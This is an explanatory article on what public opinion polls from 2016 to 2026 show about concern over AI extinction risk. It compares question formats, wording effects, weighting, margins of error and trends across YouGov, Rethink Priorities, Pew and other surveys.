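# What public opinion polls show about worry over AI extinction risk

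## How pollsters ask about AI and extinction

AI extinction risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence could cause the death of every human, for instance if systems more capable than people escape human control. Specialists have argued about it for decades. In 2016, a British pollster listed AI among possible causes of human extinction. Since spring 2023, pollsters have asked the general public specifically about the risk from AI, mostly in the United States. People who build the technology issued two waves of public warnings, in spring 2023 and September 2026.

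The results can look contradictory. In December 2025 YouGov, a British polling company, found that 75% of Britons were concerned that AI could pose a threat to humanity. Four months earlier, YouGov had asked people in Britain and eight other Western countries to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list, and no more than 16% in any country picked robots or AI. Part of the gap comes from wording, since a "threat to humanity" can fall well short of extinction. Most of it comes from the kind of question, since people who are concerned about AI may still pick other threats from a list.

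### The main formats

In the most quoted format, pollsters ask people how concerned they are. In April 2023 YouGov asked Americans how concerned they were, if at all, about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% chose "very" or "somewhat". The scale has no units, so each respondent decides what "somewhat" means.

Other pollsters show people a statement and ask whether they agree with it. The best known is the CAIS statement, published on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. It called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Days later Rethink Priorities, a think tank that advises charities and funders, estimated that 59% of US adults agreed with it and 26% disagreed. Respondents give up nothing by agreeing, and disagreement is hard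 to interpret. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* categorized the reasons given by people who rejected the statement in a later survey. Of these people, 36% said that other priorities mattered more, which they could believe while still thinking the risk is real.

Likelihood questions ask how probable extinction is, in words such as "somewhat likely", rather than how people feel about it. The answers depend heavily on the time limit. YouGov set none in April 2023, and 44% of Americans called extinction from AI at least somewhat likely. *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023), a Rethink Priorities report on a poll taken the same month, estimates that 9% of US adults thought it at least moderately likely within 10 years and 22% within 50. The answer options differ a little between the two polls, but respondents given no time limit can also count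 extinction in the distant future.

Some pollsters ask people to estimate the probability of extinction. When Rethink Priorities asked in June 2023 for the percentage chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, the most common answer was about 1%, the median was 15% and the mean was 26%. Many people gave very low figures and 13% answered zero, but a long tail of high guesses raised the mean. Headlines about this poll could therefore cite very different figures.

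Numerical estimates can be less exact than they look, because people without a settled estimate are influenced by the form of the question. *Forecasting Existential Risks*, the Forecasting Research Institute's report on a 2022 forecasting tournament, contains the best demonstration. In a companion survey, 912 college graduates gave a median chance of 2% that AI would cause extinction by 2100. The researchers then asked people from the same sample again, this time showing them examples of rare events (such as a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of death by lightning) and having them fill in the X in "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, roughly 600,000 times smaller. It isn't obvious which answer is closer to what people believe, since percentages pull them towards the range from 1 to 99 and examples of rare events pull them towards much smaller chances.

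The remaining two formats measure how AI ranks among possible causes of extinction. Pollsters either give people a list of causes and let them choose a few, or give them blank boxes to write down whatever comes to mind.

### What "concerned" might mean

David Moss, a researcher at Rethink Priorities, objected to YouGov's "how concerned" wording as soon as the first results came out. The question does not separate how likely people think extinction is from how bad they think it would be. For example, someone who puts the chance at one in a million but thinks extinction is the worst thing that could happen may well tick "very concerned", while someone who puts it at one in five but rarely thinks about it may tick "somewhat". People also answer according to what they think a question means, and it feels odd to tell an interviewer that human extinction doesn't concern them much. This probably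 raises the reported level of concern somewhat.

Elsey and Moss added a third reading, in which people report how anxious they literally are. To separate the readings, they asked one question about likelihood and another about how much people worried, in their daily lives, about the negative effects of AI on themselves and on society. They estimated that 72% of US adults worried only a little or not at all, and that fewer than 10% worried a lot or more. The daily worry question covers all negative effects of AI, including lost jobs, so daily worry about extinction alone can hardly be more common.

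YouGov's own follow-up gives some support to Moss's objection that concern and perceived likelihood are different quantities. In April 2023, YouGov asked about each separately for nine possible causes of extinction, and the totals differed for some of them. For example, 62% of Americans thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to end humanity, but only 42% were concerned about it. For AI, the totals were close, with 44% thinking it at least somewhat likely and 46% concerned.

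### Answers to questions people had never considered

Another objection applies to every question format. Someone who has never thought about AI and extinction will still choose an answer when a pollster offers one. On this view, the answer is a reflex that shifts easily, won't affect how the person votes, and is weak evidence of what they believe. Elsey and Moss took this concern seriously, calling their own results preliminary and warning of "pseudo-opinions".

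There is evidence for this besides the drop from 2% to 1 in 30 million. Naming a danger creates some of the concern that pollsters record. When YouGov asked how concerned people were about the end of the human race, before naming any cause, 43% were at least somewhat concerned. When it then named causes one at a time, 66% were concerned about extinction through nuclear weapons. Taken literally, these answers are inconsistent, because anyone who fears extinction by nuclear weapons fears extinction. YouGov attributed this to the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to find a specific story more plausible than the general claim that contains it.

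The usual reply is that such answers still show which way opinion leans, because if AI becomes a bigger subject, people will start from their first reaction, which is wary. Some data supports this. YouGov had placed its original question after one that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity", and critics suspected that this had primed people. The follow-up moved the earlier question to the end, let respondents say that extinction by AI was impossible, and listed AI with eight other dangers. The share who were very concerned went from 19% to 18%, and the share somewhat concerned from 27% to 28%, a consistency that pure noise would not produce.

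Stable overall results don't show that people hold firm beliefs, since two samples of a thousand people can have the same shallow reaction. Answers seem to hold steady when pollsters reword a question within one format, but change a great deal when the format changes. It is therefore only safe to infer trends from polls that asked the same question.

### Lists and blank boxes

In the nine-country survey of August 2025 (Australia, Britain, Canada, Denmark, France, Germany, Italy, Spain and the United States), between 9% and 16% of people put robots or AI among their top three likely causes of extinction, while between 53% and 65% chose nuclear war. YouGov (2025) published the American answers in full. They appear to be the US part of the same survey, so they add detail but don't independently confirm the results. Of 1,128 US citizens, 55% picked nuclear war, 34% climate change, 26% a pandemic,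 22% a meteor or asteroid, 16% robots or AI, 15% a volcano or tsunami, 12% a religious apocalypse and 11% the bees dying out.

The 84% of Americans who did not choose AI may still have seen it as a danger. A person who gives AI a 10% chance of ending humanity, and gives nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic 15% each, would leave AI off the list. Questions that allow fewer choices miss more of these people. When Elsey and Moss let people choose only the single most likely cause from a shorter list, 4% chose AI. List questions show how AI ranks against other threats, but not how large people think the risk is.

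Answers to list questions also follow the news. In January 2022, 43% of Britons chose nuclear war. When YouGov asked again after Russia invaded Ukraine, 61% did, while the figures for every other cause stayed about the same. The figure for AI rose by less, from 5% in 2016 and 7% in February 2022 to 17% in 2023, the year after ChatGPT came out (YouGov, 2023). Britain was one of the nine countries polled in August 2025, and the highest figure in any of them was 16%, so the British figure had not risen after two more years of rapid progress in AI.

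A list of possible causes of extinction can suggest AI to people who might never have thought of it. To measure how many people think of AI unprompted, Rethink Priorities (2024) surveyed adults in Great Britain from 31 July to 2 August 2024. It recruited them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and kept 1,452 after quality checks. The survey gave each person three blank spaces to name the things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, sorted the answers into categories such as "Pandemics" and "Technology: AI" and checked them in a second pass. The researchers then reviewed the results by hand. They estimated that 9% of British adults would name AI.

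| Cause | YouGov, Britain 2023 (up to three from a list) | Rethink Priorities, Britain 2024 (three unprompted) |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war or weapons | 55% | 42% |
| Climate change | 38% | 58% |
| Pandemics | 29% | 37% |
| Asteroids and other cosmic events | 20% | 25% |
| Robots or AI | 17% | 9% |

Nearly everyone in the 2024 study filled all three spaces, whereas people choosing from YouGov's list picked about two items on average. More answers per person should raise every figure, and the shares for climate change, pandemics and cosmic events did rise. The nuclear share fell, but many people simply wrote "war", and 75% named either war or weapons of mass destruction. AI's share also fell, by roughly half, and no similar difference in wording explains the drop.

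Rethink Priorities offered two explanations and called both speculative. People may not think of AI on their own but find it plausible once they see it on a list. Or they may think of it but fear looking silly, and feel more comfortable choosing it when it is listed. The American poll of April 2023 provides weak evidence for the second explanation. Elsey and Moss asked people to guess what share of the population thought extinction from AI within 10 years was at least moderately likely. The average guess was 18% and the median was 13%, but only 9% of respondents said they thought so themselves. People may have been attributing to others a view they didn't want to admit to, or they may just be bad at guessing what others think.

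The 9% figure is close to earlier results from the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, which used the same open format and found about 7% in the United States and 11% in the Netherlands.

### Who answers

Most of these figures come from online panels of people who have signed up to take surveys, usually for small payments. YouGov uses its own panel and Rethink Priorities uses Prolific. Because panel members aren't randomly selected, pollsters weight their answers to make the sample better match the population. If young men make up 10% of the country and 5% of the sample, each young man counts double. In YouGov's American survey of August 2025, the weights ran from 0.05 to 5.1, so some respondents counted about a hundred times as much as others. In its American polls, Rethink Priorities mostly uses a more complex method related to weighting, which models how answers vary with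 traits such as age, education and party, then applies the model to the known make-up of the population.

Pew Research Center (2025) recruits its panel by drawing home addresses at random across the United States, which gives nearly every adult some chance of selection. It interviews some members by telephone.

The difference could matter for this subject in particular because online panels probably overrepresent people who are comfortable with technology, and weighting corrects only for traits that the pollster measures. In YouGov's April 2023 poll, 63% of those who used AI tools fairly often were at least somewhat concerned about extinction, compared with 37% of those who never used them. A panel with too many frequent AI users would overstate concern. Rethink Priorities checked for a similar bias by weighting on how often people used the internet, and its estimates changed little, though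 no online poll can reach people who are never online.

The margin of error covers only chance variation in sampling. It doesn't account for a skewed panel or an ambiguous question, which are usually the larger problem with extinction questions. For a simple random sample of 1,128 people and a figure near 50%, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.25 / 1,128), or about 2.9 percentage points either way. Uneven weights make a sample behave like a smaller one, so YouGov gave a margin of ±3.8 points. Figures far from 50% have narrower margins. The 16% for AI has a margin of about ±2.8 points, so the true value could plausibly be between 13% and 19%. The poll therefore can't establish whether Americans rank AI above volcanoes and tsunamis, at 15%.

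### Telling panic from concern

In September 2026, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, an article on the news site Axios, described "an online panic" as millions of people discovered that AI researchers put odds on human extinction. Views and shares measure attention, which people also give to things that do not frighten them. Panic is intense worry that intrudes on daily life, crowds out other concerns and drives drastic demands or behaviour. Surveys can detect some signs of each of these.

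"Somewhat concerned" is an easy answer to give, so the share of people who are "very concerned" is better evidence of alarm than the two shares combined. The words people choose to describe their feelings also help show how strong their concern is. YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 US citizens to select every word that described how they felt about advances in AI. In that poll, which closed on 2 April 2026, 54% chose "cautious" and 47% "concerned", while 23% chose "scared" and 14% "overwhelmed". The question was about AI as a whole, and even so, people chose the milder words much more often.

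The daily worry question was designed to measure whether worry intrudes on ordinary life. Crowding out shows in AI's rank among other threats and in issue priority, meaning whether people name AI among the political issues that matter most to them. Rank depends on which threats the pollster lists. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* reported on a 15-country survey by the research firm Public First. Just over a third of people placed AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, but that category includes jobs and much else besides extinction.

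The most convincing sign of panic would be behaviour, such as people giving up AI tools, changing careers or protesting out of fear, but a poll captures only what people say they have done. Policy preferences are easier to record. Support for safety rules or a temporary pause fits measured concern, while a widespread demand to shut everything down at once would fit panic better, though a person can reach even that position calmly. Only repeated polls with identical wording can show whether the worry lasts for months, as a considered view should, or fades within weeks once news coverage declines, as a fright does.

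A poll with two questions about AI can estimate how many people report being worried, but it cannot show how many have an anxiety disorder. A clinician screening for a disorder asks about sleep, restlessness and uncontrollable worry over a period of weeks.

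## The first polls and the warnings of 2023

People in the field issued three prominent warnings in spring 2023. In late March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit focused on the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter asking AI developers to pause work on some of their largest systems for at least six months. More than 1,000 technology leaders, including Elon Musk, signed it. At the start of May Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies much of modern AI, left Google to speak freely about the risks. The CAIS statement, signed by prominent AI researchers and executives, followed on 30 May.

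Many Americans were already uneasy before the warnings. In January, Monmouth University (2023) found that 55% were at least somewhat worried that intelligent machines might one day threaten humanity's existence, up from 44% in 2015. ChatGPT was only two months old, but 60% had heard of it or similar programs, according to AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a list of polls that the research group updated until early 2024.

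### Extinction questions from April to July

YouGov put its extinction question to 20,810 American adults on 3 April, within days of the pause letter. In YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. *New survey 46% of Americans are concerned about extinction* labels the remaining figures as 23% not very concerned, 17% not concerned at all and 13% not sure. The large sample gives a margin of error of about 0.7 points, but the previous question, YouGov's *More than 1,000 technology leaders recently signed an open letter* (2023), had reminded people of the letter.

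The follow-up of 7-11 April, which removed that cue, gave almost the same result. Of the nine possible causes of extinction that YouGov listed, four worried more people than AI did: nuclear weapons and world war (66% each), pandemics (53%) and climate change (52%). A quarter of Americans said they were at least somewhat concerned that an alien invasion would end the human race, which suggests that people choose "somewhat" even when their concern is slight.

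Sixty percent of adults under 30 were concerned about extinction from AI, compared with 30% of those over 65. That gap is weak evidence that younger adults worry more about AI in particular, since the two groups differed just as much (62% to 29%) when YouGov asked about the end of the human race without naming a cause.

Ipsos polled 4,415 adults for the news agency Reuters from 9 to 15 May, after Hinton's departure and before the CAIS statement. Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, say 61% of Americans* reported that 22% disagreed and 17% were unsure, with a margin of error of about two points. Trump voters agreed more often than Biden voters, by 70% to 60%. The wording was looser than YouGov's. According to AI Impacts, the statement was that AI's uncontrollable effects could be harmful enough to put humankind's future at risk, and someone who thinks the danger remote can still agree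 that it "could" happen. The question also did not ask whether respondents were worried. In the same poll, 82% were worried about a recession.

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that campaigns for government policies to reduce extreme risks from AI, reported an even higher figure. It announced its launch with a YouGov survey of 1,001 voters, conducted from 18 to 21 July. According to AIPI's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*, 76% of voters believed AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. The same release lists "pressure lawmakers to take action" among the institute's aims. That is a reason to look at how the question was designed, though it doesn't make the poll wrong.

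The 76% who "believe" were answering a question about concern. In AI Impacts' list, 24% of voters were extremely concerned about a threat to the existence of the human race, 19% were very concerned and 33% were somewhat concerned, which adds up to 76%. Another 18% were not concerned at all. The scale apparently had three degrees of concern and one of unconcern, whereas YouGov's April question had two of each. Someone who would have picked "not very concerned" in April had to choose between "somewhat" and "not at all" in July. If everyone who was "not very concerned" in April had moved up to "somewhat", the April total would have been 69% instead of 46%. So the difference in scales alone could account for most of the gap between the two polls.

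Neither figure implies that AI affected how people voted. AIPI acknowledged in its release that AI was less salient than other political issues, and AI Impacts, citing Gallup, estimated in *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) that fewer than 1% of people considered AI the most important issue.

### Rethink Priorities in April and June

Rethink Priorities ran its first poll, of 2,444 adults, on 14 April. Asked how much they worried about AI in their daily lives, 27% answered "not at all" and 44% "only a little bit" (72% together, because of rounding). Another 21% answered "a fair amount", 7% "a lot" and 1% "nearly all the time".

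Elsey and Moss also found that 48% expected AI to do more good than harm, while 31% expected the reverse. People who expected more harm were much more likely to worry, and this link was stronger than the one between worry and expecting extinction within fifty years. Elsey and Moss suggested that losing a job is easier to imagine than the end of humanity, and that people may brood more over things they can do something about. Another possible reason is that a general question about good and harm covers every kind of concern. Either way, much of the daily worry was probably about something other than extinction.

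The second poll ran on 2-3 June, three days after the CAIS statement. Rethink Priorities (2023) showed the statement to 2,407 adults and asked, in random order, whether they agreed with it and whether they supported it. The results were similar, with 59% agreeing and 26% disagreeing, and 58% supporting and 22% opposing. Other pollsters tested the same sentence. AI Impacts lists a YouGov poll of 5 June in which 55% agreed and 18% disagreed, while in AIPI's July survey 70% agreed and 11% disagreed. AIPI surveyed voters, not all adults, and much of its questionnaire was about the dangers of AI.

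In the June estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100, the most common answer was about 1%, the median was 15% and the mean was 26%. A made-up example shows how these figures can differ so much. Suppose ten people answer 0, 1, 1, 3, 10, 20, 25, 50, 60 and 90. The most common answer is 1, the median is 15 (halfway between the fifth and sixth answers, 10 and 20), and the mean is 26 (the total, 260, divided by ten). If the person who said 90 had said 50, the mean would fall to 22 and the median would not change. In a real poll, some people who answer 50 may only mean that they have no idea.

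There are good reasons to distrust even the median of 15%. In an April poll that used words instead of numbers and asked about shorter periods, an estimated 66% of adults called extinction from AI "not at all likely". In March, Public First asked people to choose among six ranges for the chance of extinction from AI in the next hundred years, and the median was 1%. AI Impacts argued that people's real estimate, if they have one, must be far below 15%, because they rate several other threats as more likely than AI. If four bigger threats each had a chance above 15%, humanity's prospects would be very poor. This argument assumes that people's answers are consistent with each other, which the polls give little reason to believe, but it is still a reason not to quote 15% as what Americans think.

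### Why some people rejected the statement

To learn the reasons behind the 26%, Rethink Priorities recruited a new sample of 1,101 Americans, asked them to explain their answers and sorted the comments of the 342 who disagreed. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 36% of them thought other priorities more important, 23.4% denied that AI would cause extinction and 21.6% said that it was not a threat yet. (A later press release, Rethink Priorities' *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation* (2023), gives 7.9% for "not yet", but that is the share who gave both that reason and other priorities.) Smaller groups thought that people would keep AI under control (8.8%), pointed to its benefits (8.8%), or considered it incapable of harm, typically because it isn't sentient (5%). Only 2.9% mentioned science fiction.

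Many of these people objected to the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war. "It's not nuclear war bad," one wrote. If the proportions held for the whole population, only about 6% of US adults (23.4% of 26%) would both reject the statement and say outright that AI won't cause extinction. This figure is rough because the sample was unweighted and young, with a median age of 30, and respondents may have come up with their stated reasons afterwards.

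The comments may also explain why people aged 18 to 24 were the most likely to disagree with the statement in the June poll, although young adults had been the most concerned in YouGov's. Among those who disagreed, 43.3% of the younger half said that other priorities mattered more, compared with 27.8% of the older half, and climate change came up often. A young person can worry about AI and still resent seeing it placed beside a threat that seems more urgent. The "not yet" answers are probably the least convincing now, including one from a respondent who dismissed the danger because Siri could not reliably take down a text message.

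### Whether the warnings moved opinion

Pew Research Center (2023) found that the share of Americans who had heard or read a lot about AI rose from 26% in December 2022 to 33% in early August 2023. Over the same months, the share more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% to 52%, though this question does not mention extinction. All three warnings came out during this period, but ChatGPT was also spreading and there was a great deal of news about jobs, cheating and fake images.

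The evidence on extinction itself is thinner. YouGov's American series begins after the March letter, so it can't measure the letter's effect. Three sets of repeated questions come closest to a before-and-after test.

| Answer | Earlier poll | Later poll | Warnings in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named AI, unprompted, as a likely cause of extinction (Existential Risk Observatory) | 7%, December 2022 | 12%, April 2023 | Pause letter |
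| Worried at least "a fair amount" in daily life (Rethink Priorities) | 28%, April 2023 | 32%, June 2023 | Hinton, CAIS statement |
| Very or somewhat concerned about extinction from AI (YouGov) | 46%, April 2023 | 43%, November 2023 | Hinton, CAIS statement |

The change in daily worry was small. If one American is picked at random from each month, there is about a 36% chance that the June person is more worried, a 31% chance that the two are equally worried and a 32% chance that the June person is less worried. Counting ties as half, the June person is more worried 52% of the time, where 50% would mean no change, and Rethink Priorities' range of uncertainty included no change. Nearly all the movement was from "not at all" to "a fair amount". The share who worried "a lot" or "nearly all the time" was 8% in both months, so the most intense worry did not grow in the days after the CAIS statement.

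YouGov's figures went the other way. To tell whether a fall from 46% to 43% could be chance, one has to allow for error in both samples. For simple random samples of 20,810 and 1,989 people, the margin of error on the difference is

1.96 × √(0.46 × 0.54 / 20,810 + 0.43 × 0.57 / 1,989) ≈ 2.3 percentage points.

Almost all of this margin comes from the smaller November sample. The three-point fall is just outside it, but the margin leaves out the effect of weighting. Many published polls leave this out too, according to Langer Research's *MoE Machine*, an online calculator for such comparisons. In YouGov's August 2025 survey, weighting widened the margin by a factor of about 1.3. The same factor here would give a margin of 3.0 points, as large as the fall. Concern may have slipped a little or stayed where it was, but these numbers are hard to reconcile with a lasting rise after Hinton's departure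 and the CAIS statement.

The shift was bigger among the unconcerned. If YouGov listed the answers in the same order both times, the share "not concerned at all" rose from 17% to 23%, well outside the margin. But 47% of people in the follow-up of 7-11 April were already unconcerned or thought extinction by AI impossible, and the two unconcerned answers in November also add up to 47%. Only the large poll of 3 April, which reminded people of the pause letter, differs, so the surrounding questions are a likelier explanation than a change of opinion over seven months, such as a backlash against the warnings.

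British polls show no sign of a lasting jump either. YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* reported that 18% of Britons thought first of the risks to humanity's survival when AI came up, about the same as in May. It appeared after months of headlines about extinction, in the week of the AI Safety Summit, an international meeting that Britain hosted in autumn 2023. By mid-2023 more Britons were choosing AI from YouGov's list of possible causes of extinction, but Britons overall were no more likely than a year earlier to expect an extinction event in their lifetime.

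In the table, only unprompted mentions clearly rose, from 6.9% to 12.3%. With about 300 people in each survey, the margin of error on that difference is a little under five points, so the rise is probably real, at least among Americans who take surveys on Prolific. The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns for caution about AI, attributed the rise to news coverage of ChatGPT, which at least 80% of its April respondents had heard of. The pause letter came out in the same period, and its effect can't be separated from that of the ChatGPT coverage in this data.

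Two experiments from April 2023 tested the effect of a warning more directly. In one, a follow-up poll, YouGov randomly gave people one of three versions of a question about a six-month pause. Support was 57% when the question left out the letter, 61% when it described the letter and its fears, and 60% when it added the critics' reply. With roughly 330 people per version, differences of up to seven points could easily be due to chance. Describing the letter made no detectable difference, though many respondents may already have heard of it.

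Reported concern rose after longer exposure. The Existential Risk Observatory showed 350 Americans, in groups of 50, one of seven articles or videos about the danger, and asked the same questions before and after. Average concern rose by between 0.7 and 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10, most for items from *The Economist* and CNN and least for a Fox News video. Average estimates of the chance of extinction rose by between 4 and 11 percentage points, most after an article in *Time* that called for AI development to be shut down. But participants could have guessed what answers the researchers hoped for, and nobody checked whether the effect lasted a month.

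The Observatory's later surveys suggest that the warnings of May 2023 did little to keep people thinking about AI. In April 2024, 15% mentioned it unprompted, too close to the 12% of a year earlier to count as a change. Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* ("xrisk" means existential risk) reports larger increases after that, to 24% in December 2025 and 34% in 2026. The Observatory calls its method rough and doesn't consider the 34% very meaningful on its own, since some participants clearly don't take the questions seriously, but it has more confidence in the trend.

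## From the end of 2024 to August 2026

By late 2024, fewer Americans were concerned about extinction from AI than in 2023. Nanji reported in *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* that 36% were very or somewhat concerned when YouGov asked 1,110 people its extinction question between 27 November and 3 December. The figure was higher, at 49%, among those who said they knew a great deal about AI.

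### The fall and recovery in YouGov's figures

| YouGov poll | People asked | Very or somewhat concerned about extinction from AI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 1,132 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 1,112 | 43% |
| March–April 2026 | 1,099 | 45% |

YouGov (2025) described the March 2025 result as little changed from December. Concern then rose six points to 43% by the end of June (YouGov, 2025).

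That rise is only slightly larger than the margin of error. For two simple random samples of this size, the margin on the difference is about 4.0 points. The weights in YouGov's March 2025 poll had a mean of one and a standard deviation of 0.921, which by the usual approximation multiplies the margin by √(1 + 0.921²), or about 1.36. If the June weights were similar, the margin was about 5.5 points. The published percentages are also rounded, so the difference between the two samples could have been from about five to about seven points.

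A later poll gives stronger evidence of the rise. When YouGov repeated the question in April 2026, 18% of respondents were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. The total of 45% was eight points higher than in March 2025, with a margin of error on the difference of about 5.4 points. Over the same period, the share who were not very or not at all concerned fell from 49% to 38%. Concern almost certainly grew, but only back to roughly its level three years earlier.

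The evidence for the recovery is stronger than the evidence for the earlier fall because the polls are more comparable. In both March 2025 and April 2026, YouGov polled adult citizens and placed the extinction question last among its published questions on AI, after a list of 15 other possible harms. The 2023 polls covered all adults and asked different questions around the extinction question, which may account for some of the drop.

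Americans became more negative about AI in general as their concern about extinction rose. YouGov found that the share expecting AI to affect society negatively rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025. From March to June 2025, the shares who were very concerned about deepfakes, dependence on technology, loss of creativity, and loss of face-to-face contact each rose by about five points. Concern about extinction probably rose as part of this wider change, since it doesn't stand out from the other concerns in these figures.

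Worry about extinction also remained much less intense than other concerns. In April 2026, 18% of respondents were very concerned about extinction. For the 15 other harms, that share ranged from 37% (reinforcement of societal biases) to 63% (deepfakes), with job loss at 45%.

### Questions that look alike

Yahoo/YouGov (2025) polled 1,770 adults from 23 to 27 October 2025, with a margin of error of 3.1 points, and 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that "AI will destroy humanity", according to Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things* (2025). This figure isn't comparable with the 43% from June, because the June question was about concern and this one was about likelihood.

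The other answers in the Yahoo/YouGov poll are a reason for caution about the 53%. Between 53% and 64% of respondents rated each of five of the poll's statements about the future of AI as likely, whether the outcome was good or bad. For 60%, it was likely that AI would help solve problems such as curing cancer, while 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence and 63% thought it likely that AI would become so intellectually advanced that humans could no longer control it. The last two shares add up to 124%, so at least 24% of respondents must have called both outcomes likely. The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, but few people who had thought about the subject would expect both. Many respondents may have chosen "somewhat likely" for anything they could imagine happening.

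That same month, the Future of Life Institute (2025), the organisation behind the 2023 pause letter, reported that half of Americans thought it very likely that advanced AI would cause significant harm to humanity if companies developed it without proper safeguards. Someone who trusts that the safeguards will exist can agree with this statement without expecting any harm, let alone extinction.

In a survey published in March 2026, YouGov asked 2,177 adult citizens how concerned they were that "a technology" would end the human race, and 41% were very or somewhat concerned. This result is the easiest to mistake for part of the main series, but the question did not mention AI. Taken literally, it also covers nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, so the figure should be well above the one for AI alone. Instead it was four points below the April figure for AI, a difference within the margin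 of error. The rest of the survey was about how computers, smartphones and social media affect people's sleep, attention and privacy, and respondents probably had those technologies in mind.

### Pew's general concern question

Pew Research Center (2026) asks whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. It surveyed 3,488 adults from 22 to 28 June 2026, with a margin of error of 1.8 points. In August, McClain and Park (2026) reported in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* that 52% were more concerned, 37% felt both equally and 9% were more excited. Apart from a jump between December 2022 and August 2023, the share who are more concerned has hardly changed. It was 52% in 2023, 51% in 2024 and 50% in 2025.

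This question is hard to read as a measure of fear about extinction because the phrase "daily life" brings to mind work, school and customer service. In the same survey, McClain and Park found that 71% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. The question also asks people to compare their concern with their excitement, so the answers reveal little about how strong either feeling is. Someone who is mildly uneasy about chatbots and not excited at all counts as "more concerned", while someone who dreads extinction but longs for medical breakthroughs may well answer "equally".

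The trends confirm that the two questions measure different things. The share of people concerned about extinction in YouGov's polls rose by eight points between March 2025 and April 2026, while the share more concerned than excited in Pew's surveys rose by two points between June 2025 and June 2026. Young adults moved in opposite directions on the two questions. The share of under-30s who were more concerned than excited rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026. The share of under-30s concerned about extinction fell from 60% in April 2023 to 43% in April 2026, while the share among people over 65 rose from 30% to 44%. These age groups are small, with margins of error of roughly seven to nine points in the 2026 poll, but the 30-point gap between young and old had disappeared by then.

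In February 2026, Pew asked whether AI's impact on society, and on respondents themselves, would be negative over the next 20 years (Pew Research Center, *Younger adults are more wary of AI's potential impact on society*, 2026). This question comes a little closer to measuring worry about extinction, because it concerns the future and covers more than daily life. But even a "very negative" answer could refer to mass unemployment or widespread fake news, and anyone who expects extinction later than the 2040s has no way to report it.

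### Belief without priority

*The Argument*, an American online magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026 about both AI extinction risk and their political priorities. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported that 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct. Only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues, and 25% thought extinction was likely but did not name AI.

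If 27% of voters thought extinction likely and 25% thought so without naming AI as a top issue, about 2% both thought it likely and named AI. So roughly 7% of the voters who thought extinction likely (2 out of 27) named AI as a top issue, compared with about 5% of all other voters (4 out of 73). Rounding makes both figures approximate, but voters who thought AI would probably kill everyone seem to have been hardly more likely than other voters to treat it as a priority.

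The 27% is also about half the 53% that Yahoo/YouGov found seven months earlier. Registered voters differ somewhat from adults in general, and "destroy humanity" is vaguer than extinction, but neither difference seems large enough to explain the gap if people's beliefs were settled.

Daily worry, by contrast, had grown. Rethink Priorities asked about it again in Pulse, a large repeated survey whose second wave reached about 5,600 US adults between February and April 2025. Jamie E and Moss (2025), in *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence (Wave 2 of Pulse)*, estimated that 19% did not worry at all about AI's effects, 37% worried only a little and 29% a fair amount. The remaining 15% or so worried a lot or nearly all the time, compared with 8% in 2023. An American picked at random in 2025 had a 59% chance of being more worried than one picked in April 2023, counting ties as half.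 The same comparison with Pulse's first wave, in the summer of 2024, gives 51%, so most of the increase had happened by then.

Most people still worried little or not at all, but the increase in daily worry is some evidence against the claim that the public has stayed calm. Concern about extinction probably explains little of the increase, since the share of people concerned about it in YouGov's polls was nine points lower in March 2025 than in April 2023.

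### Explaining the gap

YouGov's poll of April 2026 casts doubt on the simplest explanation, given in the headline on Jain's article, that voters "don't care". In the poll, 75% wanted more regulation of AI, including 48% who wanted much more. Saying so in a survey is easy, but indifferent people would have had little reason to choose the stronger option. The 6% may also understate how much voters care about AI, because someone afraid of losing a job to it can name the economy instead. Extinction doesn't fit so easily under another heading, so its absence from people's priorities is harder to explain this way.

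Perhaps the 27% were giving the kind of pseudo-opinion that Elsey and Moss warned about in 2023. The overlapping answers in the Yahoo/YouGov poll suggest this, as does another result from Pulse. About half of its respondents rated statements about AI on a scale from −3 to +3. On average, they agreed that AI poses significant danger (1.2), but also agreed with a statement that put ethical problems such as bias ahead of more speculative harms (1.0). People who agreed more with one tended to agree more with the other, although experts often treat these as opposing positions. Jamie E and Moss suspect that both answers reflect a broad tendency to be concerned about AI. Someone with this tendency may call extinction likely when asked and then not think about it again.

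Others argue that people do take the danger seriously and turn away from it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, apply terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people defensive and lead them to dismiss the message. They add that people engage more readily with things they can relate to themselves, and nobody has experienced anything like extinction by AI. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence of either effect in the case of AI.

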